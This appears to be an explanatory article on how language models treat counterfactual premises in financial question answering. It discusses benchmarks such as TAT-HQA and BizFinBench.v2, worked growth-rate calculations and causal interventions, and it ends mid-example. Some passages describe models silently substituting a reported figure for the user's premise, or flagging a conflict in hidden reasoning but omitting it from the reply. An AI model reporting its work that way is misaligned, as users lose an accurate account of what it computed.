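# How language models handle counterfactual premises in financial question answering

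## What a counterfactual premise is and how a model can respond to it

Financial question answering is a standard test of language models. The model receives an extract from a company's accounts, usually a table with some of the surrounding text, and a question that requires a calculation, such as finding a growth rate or the change in a balance between two years. The test's creators work out the answers in advance, and the model's score is the share of questions on which it matches this answer key.

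Most of these questions draw all their numbers from the extract, though some include a number of their own. A figure or condition stated in the question is a premise, and the value in the table or filing is the reported figure. The two are often unrelated, but a counterfactual premise contradicts a reported figure. For example, a question may give a company's total assets for 2024 as 20.98 billion yuan when the table beside it gives 20.37 billion. The model can then compute from 20.98 billion, point out the conflict, decline to answer, or use 20.37 billion without mentioning the discrepancy.

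### The form of the test

Two datasets from 2021 set the form for tests of financial question answering. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals, who wrote 8,281 questions on the earnings reports of large American companies in the S&P 500 index. For *TAT-QA*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) gathered 16,552 questions on tables and their accompanying paragraphs from 182 financial reports. Test makers still build on both datasets. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) lists DocFinQA, which pairs FinQA's questions with complete filings averaging about 123,000 words, and T²-RAGBench, which rewords questions from the FinQA and TAT-QA families so that they make sense without the original extract.

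A question from TAT-QA shows the usual steps. The table gives a software company's revenue by product, with gaming at $11,386 million in 2019 and $10,353 million in 2018, and the task is to find the percentage change. The model has to locate the two cells, subtract the 2018 figure from the 2019 figure and divide by the 2018 figure: (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 = 0.0998, or 9.98%. It also has to get the scale right, because Zhu and colleagues treat the scale as part of the answer. Financial tables often put "in millions" only in a header.

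Chen and colleagues went a step further and had their professionals write each calculation as a short program. In their notation the gaming question becomes subtract(11386, 10353), divide(#0, 10353), where #0 stands for the result of the first step. Their definition of the task fixes where the numbers in such a program come from: each is either a number from the report or the result of an earlier step. For ordinary questions that is all one needs. It leaves no room, though, for a number that appears only in the question. (The restriction lies in the definition and not in the machinery, since the model that Chen and colleagues trained could copy words and numbers from the question too.)

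The answer keys are good but not perfect. Chen and colleagues gave 200 of their questions to two outside finance professionals, who matched the key 91% of the time on average. Untrained workers from an online marketplace matched it about 51% of the time.

### Where a number can come from

A model answering such a question can take a number from the question, from the supplied document, or from what it retained from its training text, which researchers call parametric knowledge. The training text may contain the relevant numbers because the accounts of listed companies are public, as are some of the tests. This source is easy to overlook because the document is supplied so that the model doesn't need it. NExTplusplus, which maintains TAT-QA, published the answers to the dataset's test questions in January 2024, so the training text of any later model may include them.

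Models can still use memory when instructed to rely on the document. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on passages that contradicted what they remembered. Their performance dropped on every kind of task except those that require no knowledge, and they kept using memory when the task required them to use the passage.

An ordinary question causes little trouble here, because it carries no competing figure and the document mostly agrees with whatever the model remembers about the company. A counterfactual premise conflicts with the document and with any such memory. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the usual classification of these conflicts: part of the prompt can contradict the model's memory, two parts of the prompt can contradict each other, or the memory can be inconsistent with itself. The 20.98 billion in the example contradicts the 20.37 billion in the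 table, which is a conflict inside the prompt. It may also contradict what the model remembers of the company's balance sheet. The strength of that second conflict varies a good deal. For an obscure company, or a filing that came out after the model's training ended, the model may have no memory for the premise to contradict.

### Supposing and presupposing

A model may be given the same wrong number for different reasons. The person asking may be exploring a hypothetical case, have the figure wrong, have mistyped it, or know something that the document does not contain. Philosophers of language distinguish supposing from presupposing, which helps to separate these cases. Supposing something means putting it forward to work out what follows, without claiming that it is true, while presupposing something means treating it as already settled. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) describes presupposing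 as taking something for granted as background that everyone in the conversation shares.

Such background forms easily. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, gives the example of someone who says, out of the blue, that all Fred's children are asleep. The remark requires that Fred has children. If nobody objects, the participants then take it for granted that he does, although nobody asserted it. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation.

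A supposition can also enter the shared background, so the distinction is not entirely clean. Stalnaker allows for this by treating acceptance as broader than belief, so people can accept a proposition as true for the length of an argument while knowing that it is false. The two cases differ in whether the speaker believes the proposition, and a model has to infer that from the wording.

A stated assumption is a counterfactual premise that the question marks as hypothetical, as in "Suppose total assets in 2024 had been 20.98 billion yuan. What would the growth rate have been?" The signals are words such as "suppose", "assuming" and "if", and in English also the verb forms "had been" and "would have been". Stalnaker's *Indicative Conditionals* (1975) treats the subjunctive as a conventional device for showing that the speaker is setting aside something the conversation otherwise takes for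 granted. On the same account, a plain "if total assets are 20.98 billion" is appropriate only when the conversation has not settled the figure. A table that gives 20.37 billion settles it, so a careful reader might wonder whether the person asking has looked at the table. "Assuming" can also mislead, because an analyst who half remembers a figure may write "assuming total assets of 20.98 billion" and hope for a correction.

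A mistaken premise presents the figure as fact, with no conditional, as in "By what percentage did the company's total assets of 20.98 billion yuan in 2024 fall short of the year before?" Because the number is inside a noun phrase, a reader can miss that it is a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists definite phrases of this kind among the expressions that carry presuppositions, along with factive verbs such as "regret", which imply that what follows them is true. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should refuse to answer from a document, includes more obvious examples, such as a question about how many Model Z cars a company sold when the document states that the company never released the Model Z. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how strongly their questions took a claim for granted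 and found that this swayed even models that reason at length before they answer.

A typo can look the same as a mistaken premise, but the person who made it knows the right figure. The error itself may suggest a typo, as when someone writes 20.73 for 20.37, leaves out a decimal point, or writes "million" for "billion". Writing 20.98 for 20.37 is harder to explain as a typo, though someone could have copied it from the wrong row. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the questions of real users of financial platforms, deliberately keeps some of their typos and other erroneous input.

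Sometimes the question is right and the document is out of date. Companies sometimes revise published figures, so a later report shows a different value for the same year. One company's income statement in BizFinBench.v2 has a column headed "Adjusted SPLY", meaning the same period last year, as adjusted. Someone who has seen the newer report might write: "After the restatement, total assets for 2024 are 20.98 billion yuan. What was the growth rate?" Words such as "restated" and "revised" signal this case, as does the name or date of a later source. The premise still counts as counterfactual here because it contradicts the reported figure, even though it is true. The model generally cannot confirm this from the extract alone, and a person who is wrong can use the same words about a restatement that never took place.

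Wording is a fairly reliable sign that a premise is a stated assumption, but it is much less useful for telling an error from a slip, or either of them from a real correction.

### A worked example

A question in BizFinBench.v2 shows how much an answer can depend on which figure is used. The supplied table includes the total assets of Fangda Carbon, a company on the Shanghai stock exchange, from 2020 to 2024. It lists 21.7076 billion yuan for 2023 and 20.3720 billion for 2024. The question then gives a different value for 2024, 20.9831 billion, and asks for the year-on-year growth rate with all other data unchanged.

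The growth rate is this year's value minus last year's, divided by last year's. With the premise it comes to:

(20.9831 − 21.7076) / 21.7076 = −0.7245 / 21.7076 = −0.0334

With the reported figure it comes to:

(20.3720 − 21.7076) / 21.7076 = −1.3356 / 21.7076 = −0.0615

Total assets shrank by 3.34% in the hypothetical case (−0.0334 in the answer key) and by 6.15% in the accounts. A 3% change in one input nearly halved the decline because a growth rate depends on the difference between two large numbers, and a small change in either number changes that difference by a much larger percentage.

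This premise is a stated assumption. The question ends by saying that everything else stays unchanged, a remark people add to a hypothetical but hardly ever to a fact. The premise's figure, given to thirteen decimal places, is also exactly 1.03 times the reported one. A typing slip would not produce that, and an accounting restatement would be very unlikely to. The English wording, "If the total assets ... are", is weaker evidence. By Stalnaker's rule, that form suits a matter that is still open, but the question is probably a translation, since the benchmark covers Chinese and American markets and Guo and colleagues print all their examples in English.

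The row's entries for 2020 and 2021 also look odd. They are 1,923,547 million and 1,850,295 million yuan, roughly a hundred times the later values. The original figures were most likely in units of ten thousand yuan, which are common in Chinese accounts, and "million" is probably a translation error. In those units, the entries are 19.2 billion and 18.5 billion yuan, which fit the rest of the row. The growth rate for 2024 does not depend on them. But a supplied document can contain mistakes, so a conflict between it and the question does not by itself show which is wrong.

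### Five responses

Faced with the Fangda Carbon question, a model can do any of the following.

| Response | What the user would read | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the premise | The rate alone, or with working that uses 20.98 billion | −0.0334 |
| Follow and flag | The rate, with a note that the table gives 20.37 billion | −0.0334 |
| Silent substitution | The rate from the reported figure, with no mention of a change | −0.0615 |
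| Correct and answer from the source | A statement that the table gives 20.37 billion and not 20.98 billion, then the rate | −0.0615 |
| Abstention | A refusal, with or without a reason | none |

A flag is an explicit statement that the premise conflicts with the source. A model can flag the conflict whatever answer it gives, or without answering. For example, it can flag the conflict and give both rates. A model that abstains because the figures disagree, and says so, has both flagged and abstained. In silent substitution, the model replaces the premise with another figure, from the table or from memory, without telling the user.

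People handle each other's false presuppositions in much the same ways. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob can reply that it's a girl, or he can say "She is ten months old" and let Alice notice the correction herself. Stalnaker adds that a listener may go along with the error where it makes no difference to the conversation. A financial answer similar to Bob's second reply would be "On total assets of 20.37 billion yuan, the decline was 6.15%." This gives the figure used in the calculation but doesn't mention the conflict, so only an attentive user would notice the change. The table does not capture such a reply well. Strictly speaking, the reply contains no flag, but anyone who sorts answers into the five categories still has to decide where it belongs.

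Research outside finance uses similar labels. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) studies documents that contradict what a model remembers. It uses "silent adoption" when the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict, and "flagged adoption" when the model follows it and mentions the conflict. "Silent adoption" is narrower than "following the premise" is here, because it implies that the model did not detect the conflict. A model that returns −0.0334 may have detected the conflict and accepted the premise because the question said "if".

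### What an answer can hide

The table has five responses but only two growth rates, so the number alone doesn't show how the model handled the premise. A model that answers −0.0334 may have compared the premise with the 2024 entry or never looked at that entry, and one that answers −0.0615 may have misread the question or rejected the premise with nowhere to explain why. BizFinBench.v2's format makes this worse because the model must reply in a fixed structure whose only field, "answer", holds a decimal number, so it cannot flag the premise.

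Abstention is no clearer, because the instructions give a model the same sentence to use whether it objects to the premise or cannot find the right row: "Missing relevant data, unable to calculate answer". DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, returned that sentence for Fangda Carbon. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had not attempted the problem, which may well be true, but the sentence alone does not establish it.

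Other errors produce recognisable numbers that are unrelated to how the model treated the premise. A model that forgets to convert the 2023 entry from millions to billions gets −0.9990, and one that compares the premise with 2022 instead of 2023 gets 0.0400. A model can also reach the right answer by chance from wrong working, so Chen and colleagues warn that scoring only the final result overestimates a model's ability. On some questions, different responses to the premise lead to the same answer. For example, if the question were whether Fangda Carbon's total assets fell in 2024, the answer would be yes with either figure, since both are below 21.71 billion.

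Asking the model to show its working would reveal which figure it used, since a program in the style of FinQA would have either 20.98 or 20.37 as the first number in the subtraction, but it would not show how the model interpreted the conflict. A written explanation can also leave out a conflict that the model had already identified. In the tests in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Google's Gemini and two open-weight models flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

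The working does not always show where a number came from, either. If the model has memorized Fangda Carbon's accounts correctly, its memory and the table both give 20.37 billion, so the program and the answer look the same whichever source it used. Identifying the source may require examining the model's internals. *MemoReason* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which a model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, predicted whether it was drawing on the supplied text or on memory.

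## How questions with a stated assumption are built and how well models answer them

The easiest way to make a question with a stated assumption is to add an "if" clause to an ordinary question whose answer is known. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this with TAT-QA in *Learning to Imagine*. They recruited college students with finance-related majors, who read each question with its table and text, imagined a change to one of the facts, described it and worked out the new answer. The resulting dataset, TAT-HQA (the H stands for "hypothetical"), has 8,283 questions.

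The students could word the assumption however they liked and put it before or after the rest of the question. The average question is about 24 words long, including 10 or 11 for the assumption. As with TAT-QA, the annotators received training, and their work went through two rounds of checks. Most of the questions (6,959) require arithmetic. The others ask for one or more pieces of text from the report (947) or for a count (377).

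### The inventories question

Li and colleagues illustrate the dataset with a company's inventories, in thousands of dollars:

| Year | Finished goods | Parts and unfinished goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162,935 | 323,806 | 486,741 |
| 2019 | 133,682 | 308,848 | 442,530 |

The original TAT-QA question asks for the change in finished goods from 2018 to 2019, which is 133,682 − 162,935 = −29,253. The hypothetical version adds "if the amount in 2019 was $132,935 thousand instead". The calculation becomes 132,935 − 162,935 = −30,000. (The student presumably picked the premise to get a round answer.)

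The word "instead" shows that the asker knows the table has a different figure, so the question can't reasonably be read as a mistake. The answer key accepts only −30,000, and a model would gain nothing by also pointing out the conflict.

The group behind TAT-QA also maintains this dataset, and the dataset's official page, NExT++'s *TAT-HQA*, has a second example. The original answer is 129,454 − 0, and the assumption replaces the zero with 100,250, which gives 29,204. The premise can therefore fill in a figure where the company reported nothing. However, the table row printed with the example has 243,513 and 30,300 for the two years. Subtracting these gives neither answer, so the page has probably paired the question with the wrong row.

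### Changing the table before calculating

In 2022 the best system on TAT-QA was TagOp, which Zhu and colleagues had published with the dataset. It marks the relevant numbers and words in the report, then picks an operation, such as subtraction, to apply to them. Li and colleagues thought such a system could answer hypothetical questions if an earlier step changed the table to match the assumption. Their method, also called Learning to Imagine, adds that step.

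In their notation, an ordinary answer is y = f(q, c), where q is the question and c is the context, meaning the table and text. A hypothetical question adds an assumption a, so the answer is y = f(q, c, a). Learning to Imagine builds an altered context c′ = g(c, a) and then answers the ordinary part of the question from c′. The idea comes from causal inference, where an analyst "intervenes" on a variable by setting it to a chosen value and then works out what follows. For the inventories question the method goes like this:

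1. Find the fact to change. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, reads the context, the question and the assumption together. Further layers compare the assumption with the rest, and the method then scores every number in the report. The highest-scoring number is the target, which should be 133,682. The same scoring picks the premise, 132,935, out of the assumption.
2. Choose an operator. A classifier selects one of eight ways to combine the target with the premise. Here the right choice is a swap, which simply replaces one with the other.
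3. Write the new value. The result goes into the table in place of the target. The other entries keep their values, including total inventories.
4. Calculate. TagOp takes its numbers from the edited table and subtracts 162,935 from 132,935.

The operators other than the swap need some arithmetic before the main calculation starts. Four of them combine the target with the premise by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Two more raise or lower the target by a percentage. If the assumption had been that finished goods in 2019 were 10% higher, the third step would write 133,682 × 110 / 100 = 147,050.2 into the table, and the fourth would give 147,050.2 − 162,935 = −15,884.8. The eighth operator is a swap that also adjusts one total containing the target.

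To train the first two steps, Li and colleagues needed the right target and operator for each question, and they got both without further work by the students. The dataset records how each answer follows from the table, so they could compare the original calculation with the hypothetical one. In the inventories question, the only difference is that 132,935 replaces 133,682, so 132,935 must be the premise and the operator must be a swap. They estimate that the eight operators cover more than 90% of the training questions. The method as they built it can't handle assumptions that change several related facts at once.

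### Scores on TAT-HQA

Li and colleagues first tested TagOp as it was, with training on TAT-QA only. Its F1 score fell from 68.6 on TAT-QA to 3.8 on TAT-HQA. (F1 gives partial credit for text answers that overlap with the key. For numbers it is almost the same as exact match, the share of answers that are simply right, which fell from 61.3% to 2.8%.)

TagOp's performance probably fell because all of its training questions drew their numbers from the report, so it never learned to take one from the question. It likely still answered the original question, giving −29,253 instead of the correct −30,000, but Li and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, so this is untested.

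TagOp reached 41.1% exact match when TAT-HQA was added to its training data. A variant that also learned to distinguish the original version of a hypothetical question from a random ordinary question reached 45.4%, and Learning to Imagine reached 54.4%. Four older systems stayed below 10% even after the same training. All these scores date from May 2022.

The results by operator explain most of the difference between TagOp and the new method. The table shows each system's percentage of correct answers after training on TAT-HQA.

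| What the assumption does to the reported figure | Test questions | TagOp | Learning to Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it | 570 | 47.4 | 60.5 |
| Adds to it or subtracts from it | 50 | 2.0 | 29.6 |
| Multiplies or divides it | 7 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Raises or lowers it by a percentage | 15 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Replaces it and adjusts a total | 12 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

TagOp learned to handle replacements and almost nothing else. A replacement needs no extra arithmetic because the question gives the new number and the model only has to put it in the right place. With "10% higher", the model has to calculate a new figure before subtracting, and TagOp had no separate step for that. Learning to Imagine has one and correctly answers more than half of the percentage questions. Some of these question groups are very small. For example, the 40% for multiplication and division comes from seven questions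 and varied by 14 points between training runs.

Replacements also make up 87% of the test questions in the table, so the overall score mostly measures whether a model can substitute one number for another. It is weak evidence of how well a model handles the percentage changes that analysts often use in what-if calculations.

Finding the right fact was harder than choosing the operator. Learning to Imagine chose the right operator 96.4% of the time and found the right fact 82.9% of the time. Always answering "replace" would have scored about 87% on choosing the operator. A crude word-matching rule found the right fact only 52.5% of the time, because an assumption such as "if the amount in 2019 was..." often doesn't name the row it refers to.

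If errors in the two steps are independent, the method edited the table correctly in about 80% of cases. It got only 54.4% of the final answers right, so much of the remaining loss must come from the last step, the ordinary calculation. This is consistent with TagOp's 61.3% on TAT-QA, where the questions had no added assumption. These figures suggest that the method had closed most of the gap between hypothetical and ordinary questions and was limited by a weak underlying model. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different mixes of questions.

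NExT++ keeps a leaderboard for TAT-HQA. Its newest entry, from 14 December 2023, is the RSTQA system, with 57.6% exact match. The leaderboard lists human performance at 84.1% exact match and 90.8 F1. I would not rely on this as the only measure of how well people answer hypothetical questions, because the published human scores on TAT-QA are identical.

 Li and colleagues report no human test in their paper, so the leaderboard has probably carried over the figures for ordinary questions.

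### Hypothetical questions as training material

A year later, some of the same researchers used hypothetical questions for a different purpose. Models that read tables tend to learn shortcuts. For instance, a model might learn that profit is usually higher in the later year and answer from that pattern without comparing the two figures. One remedy is to train it on pairs of tables that differ in a single number, so that the shortcut fails on one of them. Such tables take a lot of work to make, because the altered number has to agree with every total and subtotal that depends on it.

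*Hypothetical Training for Robust Machine Reading Comprehension of Tabular Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the change in the question and leaves the table as it is. In its example, the model must find the year with the larger net profit if revenue in 2019 were $38,298. The effect on the answer is the same as if the table had been edited. The training uses pairs of questions with different assumptions to adjust the model's gradient, which describes how its output changes when its input changes. The aim is to align that change in output with the change in the correct answer.

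The resulting models did better on several table-reading datasets, including a stress test the team built. The hypothetical questions stood in for altered tables, which are harder to produce. The goal was to train a model that reads the figures properly, whether or not users ask it what-if questions.

### Counterfactual Inference in BizFinBench.v2

TAT-HQA's published scores predate today's large language models. The main financial evidence on those models comes from BizFinBench.v2, the source of the Fangda Carbon question. One of its tasks, Counterfactual Inference, consists of 604 questions with a stated assumption, out of 28,860 in the whole benchmark.

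Guo and colleagues had ten practitioners screen each question, and six senior experts then cross-checked the results. The prompts average about 2,270 tokens (words or parts of words), much longer than a typical TAT-HQA item. The published examples include several tables, and the model first has to find the relevant one.

One published question concerns Sichuan Expressway, a toll-road company. It assumes that the company's net operating cash flow "increased by 21% in 2024" and asks for the compound annual growth rate over three years, which is the steady yearly rate that would lead from the 2021 figure to the 2024 one. If the 21% applies to the reported 2024 figure, the calculation is:

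((1.21 × reported 2024 cash flow) / 2021 cash flow)^(1/3) − 1

(The wording could also mean 21% more than in 2023.) TagOp failed on this kind of assumption, where the model must calculate the new figure before using it. The assumption in the Fangda Carbon question simply replaces one figure with another.

Guo and colleagues say that all the questions come from real users. This is doubtful because the figure in the Fangda Carbon premise is exactly 3% above the reported one. A script may have generated some of the assumptions, or the figures may have changed when the team standardised the wording.

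### Scores with and without step-by-step prompting

Guo and colleagues tested 21 models with two kinds of prompt. One asked only for the final answer, and the other also asked the model to set out its reasoning, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. They published the results in 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models on Counterfactual Inference and on the benchmark's 2,000 ordinary calculation questions.

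| Model | Ordinary, answer only | Counterfactual, answer only | Ordinary, step by step | Counterfactual, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.2 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 83.6 |
| Gemini-3 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 80.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.4 | 47.2 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.8 | 23.4 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
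| Kimi-k2 | 62.2 | 15.4 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.7 | 8.1 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| Grok-4 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 20.5 | 20.2 |

Two financial experts who had not helped to build the benchmark scored 100% on both tasks.

Scores vary very widely between models, but most models answer counterfactual questions about as well as ordinary ones. With answer-only prompts, 18 of the 21 models have counterfactual scores within seven points of their ordinary scores, and with step-by-step prompts all 21 are within five points. The assumption seems to add hardly any difficulty for a model such as Qwen3-32B, which gets fewer than half of the ordinary questions right.

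GPT-5 scores about five points lower on the counterfactual questions than on the ordinary ones when it gives only an answer. With 604 questions, chance alone could move a score in that range by about three points either way, so the loss is probably real. The cause is less clear because the two tasks use different questions. In TAT-HQA, each hypothetical question is paired with an ordinary question about the same table, so a drop in the score can only come from the assumption. Here, the counterfactual questions might involve harder calculations. The prompts also differ, since the published ordinary questions come with a list of formulas, some of them irrelevant, and the counterfactual examples do not.

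The effect of step-by-step prompting varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 8.1% to 55.9% on the counterfactual questions and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 23.4% to 8.1%, while GPT-5's score barely changed. The earlier *Exploring Performance Contrasts in TableQA* (2024) found that, on TAT-QA, step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of three large models by two to five points and often lowered those of models with around seven billion parameters. Model size cannot explain the results in BizFinBench.v2, where a leading commercial model had one of the largest declines.

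Claude Sonnet 4's score also fell by about half, from 79.9% to 39.3%, on a task that involves matching descriptions to earlier conversations rather than applying assumptions or doing arithmetic. A decline across such different tasks suggests a general problem with the step-by-step format. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to weak reasoning, but they don't report how many failures were wrong answers and how many were incorrectly formatted replies.

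### Three replies to the Fangda Carbon question

Guo and colleagues published three models' replies to the Fangda Carbon question, where the correct growth rate is −0.0334. All three models received answer-only prompts.

Qwen3-32B calculated the rate correctly, using the 2024 figure from the question and converting the table's 2023 figure from millions to billions. Its working never mentions the 20.37 billion that the table gives for 2024, so the reply follows the premise without noting that it differs from the table.

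DeepSeek-R1 returned only the stock "unable to calculate" sentence.

Guo and colleagues report that Grok-4 extracted the right figures and reasoned correctly, but gave a final answer that did not match its working. They blame the required output format. Elsewhere in the paper, they take the low scores of Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a sign of poor computational ability. This example does not fit that interpretation well, because Grok-4 did the computation correctly.

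The paper describes the failures of DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4 as typical of model errors but gives no count of either kind. Neither reply contains an objection to the premise. Grok-4 used the premise in its calculation but still scored zero on the question.

### Why a low score does not mean that a model rejected the premise

Grok-4 scored 4.7% on the counterfactual questions and only 9.3% on the ordinary ones, which contain no figures that contradict the table. Whatever lowered its score on the ordinary questions probably also affected the counterfactual ones, so the 4.7% does not by itself show that Grok-4 refuses to work with such figures.

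A model that rejected counterfactual premises should do well on ordinary questions and badly on counterfactual ones. Kimi-k2 is the only model in the benchmark with a large gap, scoring 62.2% on ordinary questions and 15.4% on counterfactual ones. DeepSeek-R1 has a smaller gap. With step-by-step prompting, both gaps disappear and each model does slightly better on the counterfactual questions than on the ordinary ones. So if Kimi-k2 was rejecting premises, it stopped when the prompt asked for its reasoning, possibly because a model may be more likely to accept an assumption when it can explain its answer. It may equally have been returning the "unable to calculate" sentence, as DeepSeek-R1 did, or making mistakes that it avoids when it writes out the steps. Its replies would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

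For the Fangda Carbon question, the reported figure gives a rate of −0.0615. That answer would suggest that a model had used the reported figure instead of the assumed one without saying so. Counting such answers across the 604 questions would show how often each model ignored the premise. Guo and colleagues examined 500 errors per model from across the benchmark, but they sorted them into broad types such as misread financial terms, broken chains of reasoning and imprecise calculation. An answer based on the reported figure could fall under several of these.

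Some answers may be marked wrong because the question's wording doesn't match its answer key. In one of the ordinary questions, the model must find the compound growth rate of the solar company CSI Solar's profit "for the three years from 2022 to 2024". The answer key gives 3.005, or about 300% a year, which is correct only if the calculation starts from 2021, when profit was very low. A model that started from 2022, as the wording suggests, would get about 2%.

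High scores are easier to interpret. GPT-5 scored 83.9%, so it must have used the premise in most of the questions, except any where the reported figure gives the same answer.

### Assumptions about charts

*Chart-HQA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a test outside finance, found a much larger drop. It adds assumptions to questions about charts, which the model sees as images. GPT-4 proposed the changes and wrote the questions and answers. Seven people with experience of reading charts then checked them, and only 63.4% passed. Some of the rejected questions made no sense for their chart. Doubling one value works in a bar chart, for example, but in a pie chart it would take the total past 100%. The final set has about 2,170 questions on 947 charts.

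In March 2025, GPT-4o scored 85.7% on the original chart questions and 62.5% on the hypothetical ones. The best of the 18 models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fell from 89.5% to 66.4%. Models built specially for charts did far worse. ChartLlama, for example, fell from 69.7% to 17.2%. This resembles TagOp's sharp drop in 2022, and the cause may be similar, since models trained narrowly on ordinary questions have seen few hypothetical ones.

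The general models lost over 20 points here, while GPT-5 lost about five in BizFinBench.v2. The age of the models may explain part of the difference. The assumptions here are also more elaborate. In one question, the highest green bar takes the average value of the blue bars, so the model has to read several values off the image before it can make the change.

The same question has a twist, in that the change makes no difference to the answer. GPT-4o worked out the new value, saw that it was irrelevant and kept the original answer of 51%. Three other models, including Gemini 2.0, got the original question right but changed their answer when they shouldn't have. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models became so absorbed in the hypothetical scenario that they lost track of the question. Models can therefore give a premise too much weight as well as too little. (Their instructions told GPT-4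 to write only questions whose answer changes, so this one seems to have slipped through.)

Their scoring accepts any number within 5% of the key. That margin is reasonable for values read off a chart, but on the inventories question it would let a model pass while ignoring the assumption. The answer from the reported figure, −29,253, is only 2.5% away from the correct answer, −30,000.

### Newer models

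As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public scores for current models on TAT-HQA, Chart-HQA or the counterfactual questions in BizFinBench.v2. Aveni, a British company that develops AI for financial services, includes TAT-HQA in its AveniBench test suite and has released the validation and test questions, but no results.

The old TAT-HQA scores almost certainly understate what models can do now. By November 2024, Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, answered 84% to 87% of TAT-QA questions correctly in *Exploring Performance Contrasts in TableQA*, with GPT-4 judging the answers. TagOp had scored 61.3% under exact match, a stricter standard. If scores on hypothetical questions follow scores on ordinary ones as closely as they do in BizFinBench.v2, most of TAT-HQA should be easy for a current model, and replacements like the one in the inventories question should be the easiest.

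## How far a changed figure should spread through the accounts

Most TAT-HQA questions change a single number, but other figures in the table often depend on it. In the inventories question, the premise lowers finished goods for 2019 by 747 thousand dollars, to 132,935. The lines in that column then add up to 441,783, but Li and colleagues leave the total at 442,530.

Propagation means carrying a changed figure through to the items that depend on it. It doesn't affect the answer to this question, which is only about finished goods, but the answers to other questions can depend on how far the change spreads.

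### Accounting identities

Accounts contain many identities, equations that follow from how accountants define the items. For example, revenue minus cost of sales equals gross profit, and assets equal liabilities plus equity. If one figure in an identity changes, at least one other has to change too, or the accounts become inconsistent.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tests whether models can tell consistent financial statements from inconsistent ones. Panda creates the inconsistent ones by taking the accounts of 43 large American companies and changing a single figure by between 0.5% and 20%. *Learning to Imagine* makes the same kind of edit when it writes a premise into a table, so its version of the inventories table would count as inconsistent in a test like this.

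The extract given to a model does not always contain enough information to apply an accounting identity. One link that Panda checks is between net income and the change in retained earnings, the profits that a company has kept over the years. The two are equal only if nothing else, such as a dividend, changed retained earnings during the year. A model therefore also needs information about the dividend to carry a higher profit through to the balance sheet.

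### When the old total can stay

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous treatment would update everything that depends on the changed figure. They skip this because answering a question rarely requires all of those items. For example, calculating the change in finished goods does not require total inventories.

That is a reasonable way to save work, but it fails as soon as the answer uses one of the skipped items. The question might ask for the total itself, for a share of it, or for a ratio such as inventory turnover, which divides cost of sales by inventories. Suppose finished goods in 2019 had been twice as high, at 267,364. Their share of total inventories would be:

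267,364 / 576,212 = 46.4% with the total updated

267,364 / 442,530 = 60.4% with the old total

The 60.4% comes from dividing a hypothetical figure by a reported one. It would be correct only if the question included the premise that the other inventories had shrunk by the same amount.

Only 12 of TAT-HQA's test questions have an assumption that also changes a total, so the dataset hardly tests how far a changed figure should spread. Li and colleagues suggest that a model could handle longer chains of changes by breaking them into a series of small hypothetical questions. For example, it would first calculate total inventories if finished goods were 132,935, then put the result in the table and move on to the next item. They left this for future work.

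### Interventions

Li and colleagues justify leaving the total alone by citing a principle of Judea Pearl, whose theory of causal inference they use throughout. In that theory, a model is a set of equations, each describing how one variable gets its value from others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value. The other equations stay the same, and the analyst uses them to recompute whatever depends on that variable.

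The effects therefore run in one direction, from a figure to the totals that include it. Setting finished goods to 132,935 lowers total inventories, but it doesn't change what we know about how much the factory produced. The hypothetical total is 441,783 even if an analyst doesn't need it and skips the calculation.

A counterfactual about something that has already happened needs one more step. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) sets out the procedure for the simple relation y = βx + u, where β is the effect of x on y and u is everything else that influenced this particular outcome.

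1. Abduction: work out u from what actually happened, which gives u = y − βx.
2. Intervention: replace x with the hypothetical value x′.
3. Prediction: calculate the new outcome with the same u, which gives y′ = βx′ + u.

Together these steps give y′ = y + β(x′ − x), so the hypothetical outcome is the actual one plus β times the change in x. When x is a line item and y is the total it is added into, β is 1 by definition. But the definitions of revenue and cost of sales don't determine how much one rises with the other.

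Identities do not fit easily into standard causal models. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. A standard model lets an analyst set all three at once, even to values that don't add up. They add constraints that the values must satisfy. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) treats physical relations such as the ideal gas law in a similar way. The law holds under every intervention, and setting values that break it typically leaves the model with no solution.

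A changed figure should carry through the accounting identities that include it, since these hold under any premise. Costs often rise with sales, and interest often rises with debt, but how much they rise depends on the company and its circumstances. The question has to specify a behavioural link like these if the answer depends on it.

### An income statement with two answers

An invented company has revenue of 1,000 and cost of sales of 600. What would its gross margin (gross profit divided by revenue) be if revenue were 1,100?

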